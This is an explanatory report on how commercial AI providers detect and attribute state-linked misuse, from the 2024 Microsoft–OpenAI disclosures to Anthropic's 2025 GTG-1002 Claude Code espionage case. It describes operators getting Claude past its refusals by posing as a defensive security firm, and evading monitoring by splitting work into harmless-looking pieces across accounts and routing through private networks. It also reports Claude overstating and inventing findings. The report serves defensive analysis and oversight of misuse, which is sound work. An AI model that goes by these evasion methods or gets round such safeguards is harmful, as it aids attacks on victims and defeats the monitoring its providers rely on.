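# How often state-sponsored users of commercial AI models have been detected

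## How can an AI company tell that a user works for a state?

Some people use commercial AI models on behalf of a government, including hackers, propagandists and officials who monitor dissidents. Since February 2024 several companies, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Microsoft, have published reports about such users whom they found and banned. The term "state-linked operator" covers any person or group that a source judges to work in or for a government. The reports describe only the operators that somebody noticed, so what they can show depends on how a company notices an operator and how it decides that a government is behind the account.

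Nearly all the published cases concern hosted models, which run on the servers of the company that sells access to them (the provider) or of a cloud company. Customers use these models through a web page, an app, or a programming interface that connects to their own software. Every request passes through the host's machines, so the host can log it and review it later. But users can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where its developer can't see their requests.

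### What a provider can see

The provider has the user's prompts, the model's outputs, any files the user uploads, and the commands the model issues when it works as a programming assistant. It also has account data, such as an email address or phone number, a payment card, the network addresses the user connects from, and the times of use. Investigators used most of this information in the cases described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic published the report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

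The prompts are probably the most informative of these sources. To get useful work from a language model, a user has to explain the job, and the explanation can reveal the employer. One operator in Anthropic's report told Claude to act as a senior public-opinion analyst in the service of the Chinese government. Another had it write daily briefings in an official template. The provider may also find an influence operation (a covert effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it) while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting, whereas a social network usually finds it after the posts are in circulation.

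An AI provider cannot directly see what happens to text or code after it leaves the service. Anthropic's investigators use open-source research, data from other platforms and press reports to find out, but these are sometimes not enough. For example, the view counts for a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia came from the operators' own dashboards, and Anthropic could not verify them.

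A provider also cannot see what operators do on their own machines. One China-based developer used Claude to build targeting software, but connected the software to a second model that the developer ran on an internal network, so requests to that model did not pass through Anthropic's servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concludes from two years of the company's own cases that hostile activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay on one AI model. Each provider therefore sees only part of an operation. Even that part can be misleading when access is stolen, because the activity appears under the name of the customer who lost the credentials.

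### From a signal to a ban

Anthropic's web page *Threat intelligence* describes how the company's team handles a case in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen the safeguards and share. Leads come from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public sources. The team attributes a case only "where the evidence allows".

Much of the detection is automatic. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a kind of content, such as help with a weapon, check requests as they come in. Some block a request immediately, while others only flag it for attention. After Anthropic deployed a classifier for nuclear-weapons content, some of the conversations it flagged were harmless discussions of current events. This became clear when another program looked at several flagged conversations together.

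Reviewing a user's conversations together matters a good deal for detecting state-linked operators, because much of what they ask for is office work. Anthropic's report describes a Russian procurement manager who was buying goods for defence customers through third countries. Each request (a price quote, a tender document, a search for suppliers) looked mundane by itself. Software can summarise many conversations, then combine the summaries into an account of what a user is doing overall. Anthropic has used this method to flag users of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Staff then review the flagged users, and the company acts only if the review confirms a violation.

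Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same people, using shared features such as infrastructure or work habits. Anthropic tied 16 accounts to two linked Iranian surveillance units, and 29 to one man in Bangladesh who was producing fake news. An entire Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic involved only one account. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor estimate of the number of operators.

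Other leads come from outside the company. Microsoft sells security software and follows hacking groups across its customers' networks. By early 2024 it was tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them working for states. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that its analysts collected activity from infrastructure that known groups were using and shared it with OpenAI, which then looked for misuse on its own platform. This produced the first public report of the kind, on five groups. Such leads are strong, but they can only turn up groups that the partner already follows.

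People decide whether the use is hostile, with some help from software. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes OpenAI investigators who use the company's own models to pursue leads, study how adversaries behave on the platform and judge what they are after. If the investigators conclude that the use is hostile, the company usually closes the accounts, though it may also end a service or limit access to it.

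The reports call this "disruption". In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic defines the word as banning every account it could link to the actor, and adds that this shut down the whole operation. The bans did stop the use of Claude that Anthropic knew about, but an operation can continue without Claude. Elsewhere, the same report describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on the customer's own machines with a local model, and Anthropic says the ban stopped the consultant's engineering work but did not affect the deployed system.

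A company that bans a user may also warn victims, governments and other companies. Microsoft committed in 2024 to notify any AI provider whose service it found a hostile group using, and to share the relevant data so that the provider could check for itself. Rival AI companies now share information too, and a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

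After detecting and investigating a case, a company decides whether to publish it. OpenAI promised to publish "when warranted", and Microsoft described its five groups as a sample, chosen because they best represented the techniques the industry needed to track. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases for its September report and warned that they were not typical misuse. In the chapter on biology, it also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, explaining that the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of meaning harm.

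### Deciding who is behind an account

Attribution means judging who is behind an operation. The strongest attributions match an operation's tools, servers or choice of victims to those of a group that other analysts already know. Anthropic used this reasoning for a Russian-speaking operator who attacked Ukrainian ministries and drone manufacturers. It found the methods and targets consistent with espionage for the Russian state, and its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the operator to a group called Midnight Blizzard. Both findings are weaker than a definite statement that the operator works for the Russian state or belongs to Midnight Blizzard.

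A user's targets can point to an employer even when the activity doesn't match any known group. One set of accounts compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, the Falun Gong movement and Taiwanese Presbyterians. The Chinese party bodies that manage religion deal with nearly the same set of groups, and few private clients would want files on all of them. Language and working hours also help narrow the possibilities. A team that keeps office hours in one time zone and stops for the holidays of a country there is probably based in that country. But millions of people share any major language or time zone, so analysts treat these clues as supporting evidence.

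Some operators say who they are. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the staff of three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and private networks that disguised their location. They then told the model their towns, institutions and roles, and their documents carried the institutions' branding. Anthropic checked these people against public sources before drawing a conclusion. Such checks are necessary because users also lie. A China-based user who was drafting papers for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Developers of an attack-drone swarm in Russia claimed to have Ministry of Defence funding, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be a small freelance team, not a state entity.

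Companies often grade an attribution as low, medium or high confidence. The practice comes from intelligence agencies, where the grade describes the quality and corroboration of the evidence and is not a percentage. Each grade applies to a particular claim. Anthropic had low confidence that a China-based user who was recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a state security contractor rather than an officer. It stated without a grade that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. In a case of press monitoring, it had medium confidence that a contractor was serving government clients, and high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor. It had high confidence in the link between the two Iranian surveillance units and paramilitary and domestic security bodies, where the evidence included responses to taskings from senior officials.

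Detection, attribution and disruption do not always happen together or in that order. Detection means recognising activity as hostile. In the anti-torpedo case, Anthropic detected and banned the user but said it could not attribute the work to a specific entity. The ban did not require attribution, because weapons work and using Claude from a country where the company offers no service are each enough for a ban under its rules. In Microsoft's work with OpenAI, the analysts knew the groups before they knew what the groups were doing with ChatGPT.

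An AI company could also ban a state-linked user without learning who they are. In discussing a Chinese network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic notes that its general enforcement against account abuse often catches accounts on the reseller networks such operators use. A state-linked operator banned this way would not appear in any report, although the safeguards had in a sense worked.

### "State-sponsored", "state-aligned" and the names of groups

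Companies use several terms for the tie between an operator and a government, and they don't share definitions. "State-sponsored" is the strongest, meaning that a government pays for or directs the work. Microsoft's "nation-state actor" is close in meaning and covers operators who act on behalf of a state programme or under its direction, whether for espionage, money or revenge. "State-affiliated", which OpenAI used in 2024, means that the operator has a tie to the state, but not necessarily that anyone ordered the particular activity. On its face, "state-aligned" means only that the work serves a government's aims, and "nexus" means only that some connection exists.

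In practice, companies use these labels more loosely. Anthropic calls the three Iranian propaganda operations "state-aligned" but concludes that each operator worked within or on behalf of a named state institution, which is a much stronger claim. The explanation of the evidence is therefore more useful than the label. Alignment with a state's interests can also be a misleading sign of state involvement. Some of the fake news from Bangladesh suited Indian interests, but Anthropic found no evidence that any state had directed or paid for it.

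Private contractors make it even harder to tell who works for a state. According to Microsoft, many supposed nation-state actors are businesses, and its influence-operations analysts find that these firms are often better at the job than governments' own staff used to be. A user who works for a state may therefore be a salaried officer or an employee of a marketing firm with one government client. This report counts both as state-linked and distinguishes between them where the source does.

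Group names can also cause confusion, because each company that tracks hackers has its own naming system. Microsoft names groups after weather, with a family name for each country, such as Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea and Sandstorm for Iran. It calls a group of uncertain origin Storm plus a number until it is highly confident about who or where the group is. Storm-0558, for example, later became Antique Typhoon. Google puts a number after the letters APT, for "advanced persistent threat", a system it took over with the security firm Mandiant. Anthropic gives every actor it investigates a GTG number, for "generative threat group". Criminals and commercial firms get these numbers as well as state hackers, so a GTG number doesn't indicate a link to a government.

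The same group can have several names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* explains that other security companies may refer to Midnight Blizzard as Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452. Anthropic uses the name GTG-20006 for a Russian-speaking operator that it connects with Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike have published a table that matches their two sets of names, but they did not set out to create a single standard. Anyone who adds up the companies' reports could therefore count one group twice. They could also count two groups as one if a report describes activity as "consistent with" a known group when the activity really comes from a separate group.

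### Skill and care

Analysts used to treat technical skill as evidence that a state was involved, because an intrusion that needed custom tools and many trained people suggested an organisation with a budget. Anthropic now holds that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because an activist with stolen credentials, a criminal crew and the operator of GTG-20006 all used AI agents to run campaigns against many victims at once. Anthropic selected its cases for being notable, so they show what the most successful amateurs can do but are weaker evidence of what ordinary ones can. Even a few such successful amateurs weaken the inference from skill to state.

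Operational security is the care an operator takes to hide identity, location and purpose. It doesn't always go with technical skill. A French-speaking criminal in the September report built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for login secrets, but he left the address of his staging server and the access tokens of several of his Telegram bots exposed. The Iranian propagandists hid their network location well enough to open accounts from a blocked country, but then typed in the names of their employers.

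Anthropic sometimes treats sophistication and concealment as if they went together. In its discussion of biology, it takes open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, and expects sophisticated users to conceal what they want. They may hide their intent, but another case in the same report suggests that they do not always hide who they are. A China-based user who was collecting intelligence on American microwave weapons worked through more than a dozen databases, ranked sources by credibility and borrowed formal analytic methods from Western intelligence agencies. Anthropic judged the tradecraft to be "state-grade", yet the user had told Claude that they wrote defence intelligence, edited an internal publication and led a team of three.

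## What did the first reports, in 2024 and 2025, find?

### The disclosure of 14 February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published matching reports on five hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two were Chinese, one was Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. Microsoft was already following all five, and its data on their servers had led OpenAI to the groups' accounts.

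Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, is a Russian military intelligence group that was attacking organisations connected with the war in Ukraine. Its operators asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to conventional military operations there. They also asked for help with simple scripts for tasks such as selecting data or handling files.

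Emerald Sleet is a North Korean group that emails experts on North Korea while posing as universities or charities, hoping they will reply with their views on policy. It used the models to find think tanks and specialists to approach, and to draft text that probably went into such emails. It also asked the models about publicly known software flaws, including "Follina", a flaw in a Microsoft support tool.

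Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, used the models to write phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening a harmful file or website. One posed as a message from an international development agency. Another was meant to draw prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the group had built. The group also asked how to turn off antivirus software.

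The first of the Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon, researched companies and security tools, debugged code, and asked about commands an attacker would use after getting into a system. The second, Salmon Typhoon, has a history of attacking American defence contractors, but it mostly used the model as a search engine. It asked about foreign intelligence agencies, notable people and other hacking groups, and used the model to translate technical papers. The model refused its request for code that might have had a malicious purpose.

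Microsoft reported that Salmon Typhoon's exploratory use lasted throughout 2023, so the group may have had access for many months before the ban. Neither company said when it first noticed any of the accounts.

Both companies thought the groups had gained little. Microsoft reported finding no "significant attacks" using the language models it monitored closely, and said attackers were treating AI as one more productivity tool. It published anyway to expose what it called "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known groups. OpenAI had earlier worked with outside security experts to test how much GPT-4, its best model at the time, could help an attacker. The experts found "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI already offered, and OpenAI judged the five groups' behaviour consistent with that result. It also conceded that it could not stop every instance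 of misuse.

### Hacking groups after February 2024

OpenAI then published regular reports that covered state hackers alongside propagandists, scammers and ordinary criminals. *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) describes three cases of state-linked hacking, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes one. OpenAI's reports of June and October 2025 together added three more. In all seven cases, OpenAI relied on a tip or on something outsiders already knew about the group, such as its servers or an earlier campaign that a security firm (Trellix, Proofpoint or Volexity) had described.

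| Operators | Country | What connected the accounts to earlier activity | OpenAI's wording | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter | China | A tip about phishing emails, then shared servers | accounts "likely belonged to a suspected China-based adversary" | OpenAI, October 2024 |
| CyberAv3ngers | Iran | A tip | accounts "appear to belong" to the group | OpenAI, October 2024 |
| STORM-0817 | Iran | A tip | "attributable to STORM-0817", on a source's assessment | OpenAI, October 2024 |
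| Emerald Sleet and Sapphire Sleet | North Korea | A tip from an industry partner | "potentially associated" with known groups | OpenAI, February 2025 |
| Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda | China | Shared servers | accounts "associated with" groups that others attribute to China | OpenAI, June 2025 |
| Korean-language operators | No finding, though the pattern fits North Korea | Overlap with a campaign that Trellix described | "not able to independently make an attribution" | OpenAI, October 2025 |
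| UTA0388 | China | Overlap with Proofpoint's and Volexity's findings | "hallmarks consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence | OpenAI, October 2025 |

OpenAI did not grade any of these attributions as low, medium or high confidence. In the three cases from 2024, the attribution came from an unnamed party that OpenAI called "a credible source", so readers cannot assess how reliable it is.

In May 2024, an unnamed source warned OpenAI that a group called SweetSpecter was emailing the company's staff while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment carried SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer, but filters kept the emails out of corporate inboxes. While studying the servers behind the campaign, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used them. The users had asked how to find systems with a notorious flaw in the Log4j software, how to exploit a prominent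 carmaker's systems, and what attachment names would get past email filters. Although these requests were fairly incriminating, OpenAI found the accounts through the phishing campaign.

CyberAv3ngers, which public reporting ties to the IRGC, attacks industrial equipment. It had recently attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania, and it had disrupted the water supply in part of County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. Its members asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial routers and for lists of electricity companies in Jordan. OpenAI thought an attacker would once have found much of this with a search engine. But the members also asked about products that nobody had previously associated with the group, which helped defenders see where it might strike next.

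When the Iranian operators of STORM-0817 asked ChatGPT to fix their code, they pasted in parts of an unfinished Android spy program that could collect a victim's contacts, call records and location. This revealed the web domain of their test server. They were also testing a tool for scraping Instagram followers, apparently on an Iranian journalist who criticises the government. A few months later, North Korean users also accidentally revealed web addresses that held malicious programs unknown to security vendors. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the programs.

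Some of those North Korean accounts used methods consistent with Emerald Sleet, one of the five groups banned in February 2024. If they belonged to that group, the ban kept it off ChatGPT for a year at most.

The accounts connected with Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda were used for a wider range of work. Their users modified scripts for guessing passwords and scanning servers, and one researched how a language model could run a penetration test (a simulated break-in) by reading the results of each step and writing the next command. Another wrote code to make a fleet of Android phones post and like content on social networks. Several collected public information about US Special Operations Command and the networks that carry classified American traffic. Users also asked for help installing models such as DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own systems.

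UTA0388 sent phishing emails to people in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and groups that the Chinese Communist Party regards as hostile. At least one ChatGPT account used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic but protected it with a simple fixed key, and their email signatures had implausible contact details. OpenAI thought the work fitted a "technically competent but unsophisticated" operator.

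The Korean-language operators divided their work more carefully. Each account kept mainly to one job, such as converting a browser extension from Chrome to Safari, so a reviewer looking at a single account would have seen only a small part of the work. Many of the requests could also have come from a legitimate programmer. OpenAI, which blocks access from North Korea, declined to say who these users were, although their language, working hours and themes matched the security industry's descriptions of North Korean groups.

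### Google's count of groups on Gemini

Google, like Microsoft, was already tracking state hackers when it began to look for them among the users of its own AI. In January 2025 it published a study of government-backed groups that had used the web version of its chatbot, Gemini (Google, 2025). Analysts reviewed the activity with help from a language model. They combined technical signals with patterns of behaviour, according to *Google Spotted Foreign Government Agents Using Gemini for Malicious Purposes* (Constantinescu, 2025). A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the work took place during 2024.

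Google's study found many more groups than Microsoft and OpenAI had named a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* lists more than ten Iranian groups, twenty Chinese and nine North Korean, with the Iranians the heaviest users. Russian groups also used Gemini, and TechTarget puts the total at more than 20 countries. The other companies' reports from this period concentrate on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so Google's list was unusually wide.

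Google looked at the web application, so its figures leave out any group that used Gemini only through the programming interface, the natural route for automating an attack. Google found much the same tasks as OpenAI. Groups translated text, improved phishing messages, wrote code and researched defence organisations. They also tried to misuse Gemini in other ways but, according to TechTarget's summary, did not find novel techniques.

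### Propaganda and surveillance

As far as its accounts show, OpenAI found several new propaganda and surveillance networks without an external lead. It then had to infer the users' locations from their behaviour.

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts it named "Peer Review". The users wrote in Chinese during mainland business hours. They were producing sales pitches for a tool that would monitor social media for calls to protest against China, and they claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. The company could not verify these claims or see whether anyone had used the tool, which appeared to run on other companies' models, chiefly a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. OpenAI assessed only that the operators "likely originated in China".

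Another network, "Sneer Review", wrote hundreds of social media comments and then an internal performance review that explained how the operation worked, including the instruction to log into each account and check it. The activity OpenAI saw on social networks closely matched the review. One user said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI had no independent evidence for this and called the activity "likely China-origin".

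The users behind "VAGue Focus" posed as journalists and consultants from Europe and Turkey. They translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy, and offers to pay for classified documents. They also asked basic questions about hacking tools, which OpenAI took as a sign that they had little expertise. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone received the offers.

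In October 2025 OpenAI described several Chinese users who seemed to work for government bodies. One, who OpenAI thought was probably linked to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities class as high-risk. Another asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government. ChatGPT gave only public information, which did not include the answer. OpenAI thought these were individuals using ChatGPT for their own work, and did not see them as evidence that Chinese institutions had adopted it.

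The remaining operations produced propaganda in bulk. OpenAI traced several to China. "Uncle Spam" argued both sides of American disputes over tariffs, "Nine—emdash Line" attacked the president of the Philippines and Hong Kong's democracy activists, and "Sponsored Discontent" placed anti-American articles in Latin American newspapers, apparently paying for at least some of them. A Russian network, "Helgoland Bite", supported the Alternative für Deutschland party before the German election of 2025. OpenAI's investigation of Uncle Spam began with a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

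Two operations returned after being banned. Microsoft exposed one of them, an Iranian network called STORM-2035, in August 2024. OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to locate the network's ChatGPT accounts, then shared what it learned, and Meta connected one of the network's Instagram accounts to an Iranian campaign from 2021. By June 2025 the operators had returned, writing posts in favour of Scottish independence and Irish reunification. OpenAI noticed that they now seemed to keep different lines of work separate, although a supposedly Scottish account once posted in Spanish. The other operation, "Stop News", appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company. When it returned, it asked ChatGPT for video scripts and for prompts for another company's video generator.

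Operators banned by one provider can also move to a competitor. In 2024 OpenAI banned "A2Z", a network run from the United States, possibly as a business, that praised the government of Azerbaijan. Its social media accounts stopped posting for more than two months, and when some resumed, a few of the posts looked like the output of a non-OpenAI model. A year later OpenAI concluded that the people behind A2Z were also connected to an influence operation that had used Claude and that Anthropic had exposed in its March 2025 report.

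OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to rate the effect of these campaigns. The scale runs from 1 (a single platform, with little sign that real people spread the material) to 6, and most campaigns reached category 1 or 2. When STORM-2035 returned, its typical posts drew 150 to 350 views and no likes. Sponsored Discontent reached category 4 because established newspapers had carried its articles, although OpenAI could not measure how many people read them.

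### North Korean job fraud

For some years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false names so that their salaries support the regime. The scheme is older than language models, but the models are well suited to it because most of the work of getting and keeping a remote job is writing.

In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning dozens of accounts used at every stage of getting and keeping jobs under false identities. The users wrote CVs and cover letters for invented applicants and made up referees for them. They appear to have had ChatGPT answer interview questions. Once someone had the job, they used the model to help with code and to come up with excuses for avoiding video calls. They also wrote social media posts to recruit Americans who would keep a company laptop at home, so that the new employee would seem to be in the United States.

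By June the operators were trying to automate the writing of CVs. OpenAI could now distinguish a core group from what looked like hired contractors, some possibly in Africa, who filled in applications and asked about their pay. In both reports, OpenAI said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. The link to North Korea was based on the operation's resemblance to a scheme that others had already attributed to that country.

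Anthropic was much more definite in August 2025, when it said that North Korean operatives had used Claude to win and hold jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic said that AI had "eliminated this constraint" and that people who could not write basic code or professional English were now passing technical interviews.

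This is the strongest claim from the period about how much a model helped a state, but there is little public evidence for it. Anthropic illustrated the workers' lack of skill with simulated prompts that its own team wrote. Unskilled workers would also be easy to spot from their prompts because they have to ask about everything, while a trained programmer who used Claude occasionally would leave far fewer prompts. OpenAI, which looked at similar activity in June, said only that it could not independently judge how successful the schemes were.

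### How much the models helped

OpenAI reached nearly the same conclusion about hacking each time, which was that its models had not given the operators capabilities beyond what they could get from public sources. In October 2025 it still saw "no evidence of new tactics" and said its models consistently refused plainly malicious requests. Operators therefore tended to ask for pieces that looked harmless, such as a script to manage files or a routine to encrypt messages. OpenAI believes they assembled the pieces elsewhere.

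OpenAI assessed how much its models helped attackers by comparing the models' answers with what was already public. That is a reasonable test of whether a model teaches hackers something new, but it leaves out the time and labour a model saves. OpenAI acknowledged these savings in its account of the group UTA0388, whose advantage it thought came from better language, local knowledge and persistence, with "faster glue code" and quicker fixes when something failed. For a group that depends on convincing emails in a foreign language, those gains may matter more than a new technique. The finding of limited benefit is therefore well supported for technique but weaker for speed and volume. The companies were also judging their own products, and could not follow most of the work once it left their servers.

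Few outsiders could check these findings. The Washington Times (2024) accepted that most of the efforts in OpenAI's October 2024 report seemed to have failed, but noted that the scale and frequency of misuse were "not fully apparent" from it. OpenAI had put Stop News in category 3 because British organisations, including a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church, appeared to have formed partnerships with its fake news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the organisations' websites to add the partnership notices themselves. OpenAI lowered its rating to 2. In the Philippines, journalists at Philstar.com independently found part of the Nine—emdash Line network still posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

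The early findings reflect the models available at the time and how attackers were using them. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in November 2025 that until the January study attackers had used Gemini "mostly for productivity gains", and that they were now experimenting with AI-enabled malware in live operations. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had extorted at least 17 organisations with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and had let the model choose which data to steal. Later state-linked cases also went further than those in the first reports, beginning with an espionage campaign that Anthropic found running through Claude Code in September 2025.

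## How was the Claude Code espionage campaign of September 2025 caught?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the agent to spy on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, added details under oath at a congressional hearing in December, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Almost every fact about the operation comes from Anthropic, which saw only the part that ran through Claude.

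| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around the start of September 2025, or later | First hostile activity that Anthropic could confirm |
| Mid-September | An automated system flags the activity and staff begin to investigate |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, warns affected organisations and contacts the authorities |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes the case |
| 14 November | Anthropic corrects its claim about the speed of the attack |
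| 26 November | A House committee asks Anthropic to testify |
| 17 December | Graham testifies |

Anthropic has not given the date of the first hostile activity. The estimate in the table is based on Graham's statement that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of that activity.

### How the operation worked

The operators wrote a program that broke each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It connected Claude to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. The tools were ordinary ones that any security tester can download, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators' own programming mostly made the pieces work together.

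A person entered a target. Claude then surveyed the target's network, listed its services and looked for weaknesses, often for several targets at once. It reported its findings, and a person decided whether to attack. If so, Claude broke in, collected passwords and certificates, and tested which other systems they would open. A person approved the use of stolen credentials on particularly sensitive systems. Claude then searched the databases it could reach and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, and a person chose what to keep. Throughout, Claude wrote notes that let the operators resume after a break or hand the work to a colleague.

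Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around that by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing.

### What set off the alarm

To explain how it caught the campaign, Anthropic wrote only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for hostile use, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious code. He said one of these systems prompted staff to investigate immediately, but didn't say which one or what it had matched.

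Anthropic mentions no tip in the GTG-1002 case. By contrast, all seven hacking cases that OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025 relied on a tip or on something outsiders already knew about the group. If Anthropic had no tip, the case is evidence that a provider can find state hackers using only its own monitoring.

The word "sustained" suggests that the group was detected by its volume of work rather than by a single incriminating prompt. At its peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, often several per second, and some of its work continued over several days. Graham also said that the parts of the attack looked harmless separately but formed a pattern of misuse together. The speed that made automation worthwhile probably also made it easier to notice, although Anthropic has not said so directly.

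At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the group had sent its traffic through a private network that disguised where it came from, broken the attack into small pieces, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. His written statement adds that the group spread the work across many accounts. Magaziner thought that a request to find weaknesses in a system should be flagged immediately, but such flags would mostly catch legitimate customers, because defenders make the same requests and, according to Graham, use many of the same tools as the group.

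The two weeks may understate how long the group had access, because Graham counted from the first "confirmed offensive activity". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hackers appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday in the middle of the operation. That is hard to fit into the two weeks, because China had no nationwide public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025. Klein may have meant a lesser occasion, such as the Victory Day commemoration on 3 September, or Anthropic's logs of the group may go back further than two weeks. Even so, the group was probably detected much faster than Salmon Typhoon, the Chinese group that seems to have used OpenAI's models throughout 2023.

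After the case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. The methods that detected the campaign in September had therefore not been designed for this kind of operation.

### How far the intrusions had gone

The group had already stolen data by the time Anthropic understood the campaign. It targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions", a count limited to those it could confirm, and said the group had gained access to major technology companies and government agencies.

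The report gives timings for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's systems, writing code to exploit it and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, where it copied account details and scrambled passwords, created a hidden account for later access, and downloaded and summarised the results. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing this and approving what to take. At that pace, the group could have gone from scanning a network to stealing from it within a few days, so two weeks was enough time for several intrusions.

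Anthropic also found evidence suggesting that the group passed its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer operations once it had what it wanted. Banning the Claude accounts could not remove that access, so the victims would have had to find and close it themselves. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

Anthropic did not name the victims or say how many accounts it had banned. It also did not say whether any victim had noticed the intruders before Anthropic did, which would help in judging how stealthy the group was. It is unclear how soon the operation lost access to Claude, because Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, and some may have kept working for part of the ten days.

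### How much of the work did the AI do?

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic put human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Graham gave a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

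The estimate that an operator did 10 to 20 per cent of the work is roughly consistent with the two examples that have timings, in which human review took at most about a seventh of the total time. But both figures come from Anthropic's reading of the same logs, so their agreement doesn't tell us much.

The percentage also leaves out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. Once the framework was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button. The 80 to 90 per cent is therefore a share of the work of running the attacks, which is narrower than Anthropic's claim in its blog post that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign.

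Claude's mistakes used up some of the time it saved the attackers. Anthropic found that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not say how often the errors occurred or how long the checking took, which makes it harder to judge how much the group gained.

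Outside experts doubted from the start that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. She also asked how often people had to intervene and where the model had failed. Her questions are fair, because network scanners have run automatically for decades, and a campaign that uses them will include a lot of automatic work whether or not a language model is in charge.

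Anthropic also encouraged doubt by making an error in its blog post. It originally wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate. A person still could not type that fast, so the corrected figure supports the claim that the operation was automated, but it doesn't show how useful the requests were.

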